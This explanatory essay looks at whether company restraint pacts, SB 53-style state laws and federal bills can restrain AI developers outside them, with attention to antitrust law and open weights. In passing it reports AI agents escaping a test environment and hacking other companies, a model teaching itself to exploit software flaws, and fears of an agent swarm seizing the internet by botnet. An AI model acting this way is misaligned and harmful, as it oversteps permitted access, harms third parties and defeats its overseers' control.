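# Can company pacts or national laws restrain AI developers who stay outside them?

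## Pacts, laws and the developers outside them

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and during 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that development should slow down or meet common safety limits. A restraint pact could bring this about. It is an agreement among AI companies to limit the pace, scale or release of their models, or to meet common safety conditions. A national law could set similar limits. Some developers will be outsiders, meaning that a given pact or law does not bind them. Outsiders can keep advancing the frontier, which is the level of the most capable models at a given time, while the restrained companies hold back. Leakage is the part of a restraint's effect that is lost because outsiders do what the restrained developers gave up. Climate economists use the same word for emissions that move abroad when one country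 taxes carbon.

Most of the companies' own proposals concern pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, insists in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### How a pact binds

A pact rests on consent. A company is in it because it signed, and unless the text provides otherwise it can walk out again.

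A contract would bind developers most firmly, because a court can enforce it. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so rivals cannot freely contract to slow down together. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that four consumers filed a complaint in San Francisco on 18 September 2026, alleging that the pacing proposals are an unlawful agreement among four companies.

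Reputational constraints are weaker but easier to create. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contains no new legal requirements, and that President Donald Trump called it morally binding. A company that breaks such a promise faces embarrassment, and only if somebody finds out. This explains the interest in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and OpenAI head Sam Altman has said his company will follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

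A pact can also make each promise conditional on the others. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing its market and its technical lead. A promise to pause if the others pause removes part of that risk. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the fullest design. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause their own related work. Everyone studies the capability and puts precautions in place, and work resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

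Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, which move gradually from a pact to a law. In the first, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance on the conditions for a pause, and in the third, a single auditor also tests all their models. In the fourth, the state requires both the tests and the pause. Only the fourth binds a developer that never agreed to anything. Under the other three, a company that stayed out could keep working while its rivals paused.

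### How a law binds

A law can bind a company that hasn't agreed to it, as long as the state has jurisdiction. This means the company has some connection to the state, such as an office, a data centre or paying customers, that entitles the state to give it orders. The law sets duties and penalties for breaking them.

California's SB 53 is a working example, and the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the developers it covers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state's Attorney General enforces it through a civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). While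 considering the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic's leaked prospectus describes a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. For a company of that size, the penalty matters mostly because it is a public finding of fault.

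SB 53 also does not require anyone to slow down. Its duties concern disclosure, which is the usual pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. A law to control the pace of development would have to add a different kind of duty.

To decide whom a law covers, legislators often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The number of arithmetic operations used in training roughly indicates how capable a model will be, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold,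 and a hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days. However, a developer who finds a way to reach the same capability with less computation may stay below the threshold.

Governments can act more abruptly than this, and without a company's consent. Export controls legally limit sending goods, software or know-how to certain countries or firms. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with such controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that led to the Anthropic restrictions.

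### Open weights and distillation

The government could get Fable 5 switched off because Anthropic controlled every copy that customers used. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anthropic keeps that file on servers under its control and sells access to the model, so it can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, or withdraw the model.

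When a developer releases open weights, by contrast, anyone with sufficient hardware can download the model, run it and alter it. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model this way on 27 July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that one marketplace was already offering it from seven providers. No order to Moonshot could have recalled those copies. The company kept some control through its licence, which requires larger businesses that sell access to the model to negotiate separate terms. But Moonshot can enforce the licence only against people it can identify and is willing to sue.

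Developers outside a pact or law can also gain capability through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one by using its outputs, without access to its weights. The technique is common, and many developers use it on their own models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, recounts that an industry letter organised by Microsoft in July 2026 defended distillation as a widely used method of improvement, while Amodei, who did not sign, called for a crackdown on distillation at industrial scale. Distillation is a problem for pacts and laws because an outsider may use it to acquire some of what the restrained companies paid to discover. The outsider may also need less computation to do so, which makes it easier to stay under a compute threshold.

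### Three kinds of outsider

A domestic holdout is a developer that declines to join a pact open to it in its own country. Meta took this position in September 2026, after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that every lab has the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace by itself. He added that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months without asking others to do the same. Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, so Meta was a holdout from one arrangement while belonging to another. A company's refusal to join a particular pact is also weak evidence of its attitude to regulation or safety. Like Meta, Microsoft did not publicly accept the coordination proposal, yet Constantin quotes its AI chief, Mustafa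 Suleyman, defending regulation and the industry's turn towards safety.

When a developer releases open weights, the copies are harder to restrain than the company. The developer may belong to a pact and be subject to every law in its home country. OpenAI, which is subject to American law, published two open-weight models in August 2025, and in 2026 it endorsed pacing and signed the White House accord. But the people who downloaded those models have promised nothing, and they can modify them in ways that OpenAI would refuse to.

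American companies cannot compel Moonshot, a developer based in Beijing, to join their pact, and American law does not ordinarily govern what it does in China. A law with extraterritorial reach claims to bind conduct or firms outside the country's borders, but it is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property there. More practically, governments can set market-access conditions, which a foreign developer must meet to sell or offer its model in the country, or impose export controls on something the developer needs, such as advanced chips. Persuading a foreign developer to join a pact is no easier than compelling it to obey a law. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Chinese experts described both sides of the American debate over slowing down AI development as attempts to contain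 China. A company in Beijing that shared this view would have little reason to sign a pact.

These categories overlap. Moonshot is foreign to American law and also publishes open weights. Meta has fit all three categories at once. In September it was a holdout as seen from Washington, it had published the weights of its Llama models for years, and to a legislator in Brussels it is a foreign developer. A measure that addresses one of these features can leave the others untouched.

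On paper, the two instruments reach the three kinds of outsider as follows. How well either works in practice is a separate matter.

| Instrument | Domestic holdout | Developer of open weights | Developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint pact | No reach unless the company signs | Binds a developer that has signed, including its decision to release; does not bind people who download the model | No reach unless the pact admits foreign companies and this one signs |
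| National law | Binds the company with or without its agreement, if it meets the law's thresholds | Binds a developer within the jurisdiction; binds users and hosts there only if the law gives them duties of their own | Does not ordinarily govern work done in the home country; can set conditions for access to the market and limit exports to the developer |

### How the question became urgent

Events in 2026 turned this theoretical difficulty into a political one. In April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had taught itself to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios. Six days later Moonshot released the open weights of Kimi K3, which it described as competitive with the most advanced American model on general release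 (Fortune, 2026). The next day more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. On 12 September Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours; Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, observed that nothing similar was happening in China. The White House accord followed later that month, and Congress had several bills to consider, including one from July that would require independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

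People who consider outsiders a serious problem, and some who think a slowdown is a mistake, give four answers. The first is that the leading companies should bind themselves now and let the rest catch up with them later. Altman leaves this option open when he says, according to ABC News, that OpenAI need not wait for legislation before addressing safety. The second is that only binding national law will work, because a company that can decline a pact can profit from its rivals' restraint. The third is to start with an agreement between governments. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The fourth is to keep pace and prepare defences against what others build. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds a similar view. He told an audience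 in September that companies should fix unsafe products but otherwise "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

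## The case for a pact among the leading companies

Supporters of a pact argue that it would need to include only a few companies. Salib (2026) reports in the *Minnesota Law Review* that antitrust scholars see only three players at the frontier, "maybe three and a half". A few chief executives can negotiate terms directly, and if they all agree, they have no rivals left to race at the frontier. Salib himself thinks the appearance of concentration is misleading and that AI is not a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. If he is right and newcomers can still reach the frontier, each will be outside the pact when it arrives.

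Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a bill takes eighteen months to pass and come into force, models will by then be able to complete tasks about 32 times as long as they could when it was drafted. Companies can start within weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks by mid-September 2026.

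A pact can also cross borders. Congress cannot order a developer in Beijing to stop training a model, but that developer can promise to stop. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic's criteria for a credible pause call for well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped.

The case for a pact rests on the weakness of acting alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. John Schulman, chief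 scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* and added that he would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have revealed little about the dangers. He now wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of research on alignment, the work of making models pursue what their developers intend, could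 greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Besides admitting them itself, Anthropic asked governments to require them at other frontier companies, a request that belongs with Amodei's wider proposals for legislation.
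2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Chinese state media met the idea with suspicion.

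The rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, since competitors have no reason to trust a promise to slow down that they cannot check. The restraint pact is the plan's democratic coordination, which covers only developers in democracies. Chinese developers would be included only through their government. Amodei's plan therefore makes little use of the cross-border reach that supporters claim for pacts. He accepts that pacing among democracies will, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". If the lead were eight months, the companies could slow down by about eight months in total before Chinese projects passed them.

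The other chief executives replied warmly and briefly. Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and said in an interview released the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unsettled. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was concrete, but none of the replies Berkowitz quotes includes a limit on any company's pace. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning shaping rules to suit the companies they govern.

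### What companies signed in 2026

Seventeen days after the essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any foreign developer. According to Mascellino, the signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards.

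None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, which is probably why Meta could sign even though it had just refused to coordinate on pace. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success, according to Basu. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, can pursue a company whose broken public promises deceive consumers, but it doesn't need an accord to do so.

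The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common risk limits. It would be hard to show that a signer had broken terms this loose. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, which both belong to the Washington accord. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but does not belong to the Washington accord. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both, but neither document obliges them to slow down.

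### The Seoul commitments and Chinese companies

An earlier pact, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reached companies in China. Sixteen companies accepted it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including the Beijing developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later, including two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. Signers promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, this restraint is stricter than anything in the White House accord, and no American statute could have imposed it on a company in Beijing.

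More companies signed the commitments than published the frameworks they had promised. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve companies that had published such policies, none of them Chinese. Eight of the twenty signers were missing from the list, and not only Chinese companies, since Mistral of France and the American company IBM were also absent. The missing signers faced no formal consequence, because the commitments contained no penalty and gave nobody the job of imposing one.

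In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organised. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found these commitments similar to the Seoul text in many respects (*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). They cover safety testing and transparency but do not require companies to publish thresholds at which they would stop.

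DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the Chinese developers that most worry American supporters of pacing, did not sign in Seoul. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, which did sign, to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. Pact members might now need a government licence to exchange detailed technical findings with Zhipu. The Seoul precedent supports the modest claim that some Chinese developers will sign a text that governments host and nobody enforces, but it gives little reason to expect them to admit foreign evaluators to their offices.

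### How members can press a holdout

Members can start by making their promises conditional, but the power this gives a holdout depends on the terms. If members slow down only when every frontier developer does, a single holdout can cancel the pact. If they slow down once most frontier developers have joined, a holdout can no longer prevent the pact but can still benefit from it. Members could protect themselves with an exit clause that lets them resume full speed when an outsider comes within a set distance of their best models, but the restraint would then disappear just as the outsider caught up. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who decides.

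Publicity is less of a burden on members. Evaluators can report which companies admit them, and customers, investors and recruits can judge the companies for themselves. It is hard to tell from Meta's case how well this works on a large company, because the accord Zuckerberg signed did not include what he had rejected.

The strongest pressure would come from a joint refusal to deal. Members and their suppliers could agree to sell no chips or computing time to a holdout, and hosting sites could remove its model files. This would hurt because the chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company has a near monopoly on advanced semiconductors and that the Dutch company ASML has an almost total monopoly on a type of machine essential for making them. If these suppliers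 and their customers shut out a new developer, it would struggle to train a frontier model. The effect would be slower on a holdout like Meta, which already owns large data centres. The suppliers would also have to be willing to take part. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but the accord contains no commitment to withhold chips, and Huang opposes a general slowdown.

### Why antitrust law stands in the way

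Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, per se, meaning without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause risks the same treatment because rivals would be promising one another to hold back their work.

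The legal risk depends on how a pact is designed, and Felstead assesses the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact to pause together could be illegal per se. An arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors would make a pact hold, but they would also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that an agreement exists.

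Good intentions may not protect a pact from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But until a court rules that way, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, whom a lenient federal government cannot restrain.

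The consumers filed their complaint in San Francisco six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and argue that a slowdown could harm people who pay for the companies' services, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' statements as acceptance. It contains no leaked documents. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew the risk and Altman's as proof of intent, Stan reports. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

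These are allegations, and the plaintiffs must meet a demanding standard. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to include more than parallel behaviour to suggest an agreement, and chief executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. But closer coordination among the companies would make the plaintiffs' case easier to establish.

AI companies that jointly cut off a developer for distilling their models would be in a similar position to the Fashion Originators' Guild of America. In the 1930s this association of dress designers and textile makers tried to stop rivals from copying its members' designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. By 1936 members sold over 60 per cent of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more. In *Fashion Originators'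 Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott violated antitrust law. It held that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying itself broke the law, because competitors could not set up their own system to punish it.

Courts have since become somewhat more lenient towards joint refusals. After *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), they generally condemn a boycott automatically only if the firms involved have market power or control something a competitor needs. A boycott by the leading chip and cloud companies would still fit that description, and one by weaker companies would put little pressure on a holdout. A single supplier may usually choose its own customers, so Nvidia could refuse to supply a holdout on its own, but it could not safely agree with its competitors to do so.

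### Safe harbours and the charge of a ruse

Companies can already do a good deal together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released, possibly because they feared regulators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing avenues leave companies more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. However, sharing test methods and incident reports is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product, which a pact to slow down requires.

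Felstead offers several ways to protect a narrow agreement of that kind:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act now excludes agreements that restrict output. An amendment could admit restrictions linked to a specific danger, provided that they are transparent, temporary and open to review.
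- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. This would protect warnings between developers, but not a pause.
- The Department of Justice and the FTC could issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them.
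- Companies could submit a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask how it would apply the law, a procedure called a business review.

Companies can learn what federal enforcers intend from guidelines and reviews, but only Congress can stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. If a statute required the pause, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

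The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for more than this, seeking a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. In March, Felstead had found some hope in Ferguson's earlier vote against withdrawing the old guidelines. The matter was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is enough or safety coordination needs special protection.

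Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The suspicion has an economic basis, because companies that agree to slow down spend less on racing one another and keep their places in the market, as members of an ordinary cartel would want. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but observes that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which is ahead in the race and already does much of what it wants the government to require of others.

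Karpf also attacks the plan's main safeguard, the embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing either to draw salaries from the industry's funders or to earn far less than the engineers beside them and eventually apply for those jobs. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. This is a serious objection to evaluators whom a company invites and can dismiss, but it would lose much of its force if a government appointed them. The companies' profit motive does not mean the danger is imaginary. A safe harbour that expires and keeps prices and customers out of the agreement would leave much less room for a cartel than a broad exemption would.

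### Evidence from chemicals and synthetic DNA

The chemical industry has tried a pact of this sort. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and other matters. For years the programme had no outside certification, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed some 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members cut their emissions, relative to others in the same line of business, more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

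Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, published the same year, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company that owns the plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. By the same logic, AI companies might keep a promise to stop their agents from hacking strangers, because such hacking embarrasses them, but break a promise to delay the release of a profitable model.

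In 2009 several companies that make synthetic DNA founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check buyers and screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. One founder, GenScript, has large operations in China, so the pact reached across national borders. The consortium estimates that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. The remaining 20 per cent matters more than its size suggests, because somebody who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one supplier that does not check. Suppliers outside the consortium also save the cost of screening.

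Membership did not guarantee good screening either. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them, including consortium members. Meanwhile, a White House framework of April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen, which would have given providers outside the consortium a commercial reason to start screening. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

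## The case for binding law at home

A law, unlike a company pact, binds developers that never agreed to it. If Congress limited frontier AI development, Meta would have the same duties as Anthropic, and no US developer could opt out. A company could still break the law, but a regulator could then fine it or order it to stop.

Law also removes the competitive penalty for caution. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but not if the same rule binds them all. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in a 1973 essay on hockey helmets. Players who thought helmets were sensible still didn't wear them because their opponents didn't, and only a rule for everyone could give them the protection they wanted.

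Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's view that a single defector could endanger everybody, however carefully most frontier developers behaved. Senator Adam Schiff of California likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he argues that only legislation can make every company admit them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signers wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

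How much of this a law achieves depends on what it requires. If a statute requires only reports, a holdout must write them but can keep racing.

### How California's SB 53 works

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model above its compute threshold. Heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines affiliates as companies under common control, so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

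Take a developer with $2 billion in revenue that plans a model of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold.

1. **Before training** it needs no permit and has to pass no test. It must have a published safety framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
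2. **While its own staff use the model**, the framework must also deal with the dangers of that use, including the possibility that the model gets around oversight, and must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The company sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
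3. **Before release** it publishes a transparency report. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the contents: the model's capabilities, intended uses and limitations, the results of risk assessments, and whether outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers with less revenue owe a report at this point too, as ZwillGen, a law firm, notes.
4. **After a critical safety incident** it has 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
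5. **If it breaks these rules**, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

A company also violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. The law thus turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, even for a developer that would never have joined a pact. But each developer writes its own framework, so Meta may set its danger thresholds higher than Anthropic does, and the law will hold each company to its own. The law doesn't require an outside audit or stop a release that the company's framework allows.

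Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a model, developers would have had to put safety protocols in place and be able to shut the model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the 2025 version of the bill dropped both provisions. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the lighter approach. Legislating early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can be based on. They call it a first step and say more should follow.

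New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, against California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the only part of the act that could have blocked a model's release. Illinois has since adopted a similar law.

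### The unpublished federal review

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary arrangement. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a review process for frontier models, and on 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House. The administration did not plan to publish it, so Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the terms from people familiar with them. A developer may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. During that time, the developer's employees apparently have limited use of it.

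The framework reportedly covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. The June order lets officials classify the tests used to decide which models count, and it leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

Smaller companies complain that they had no part in the framework. Nolan's source says only a handful of firms were in the room when officials went through it. Open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model for review or what would happen if they did. Some expect customers to prefer closed models that Washington has reviewed, and fear that the arrangement will entrench the companies that helped shape it. Being left out also helps them, because a company trying to catch up with the leaders faces fewer obstacles if nobody reviews its models.

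Because the review is voluntary, developers can still stay outside it. Declining may be risky, because the same government has already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. But a developer under this kind of pressure can't look up what it is required to do or challenge a rule it hasn't seen. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency to take over the review so that the public can question it.

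### What the federal bills would do

By early December members of Congress had put forward three detailed bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing and in how far the government can go beyond testing.

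The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July. It required audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

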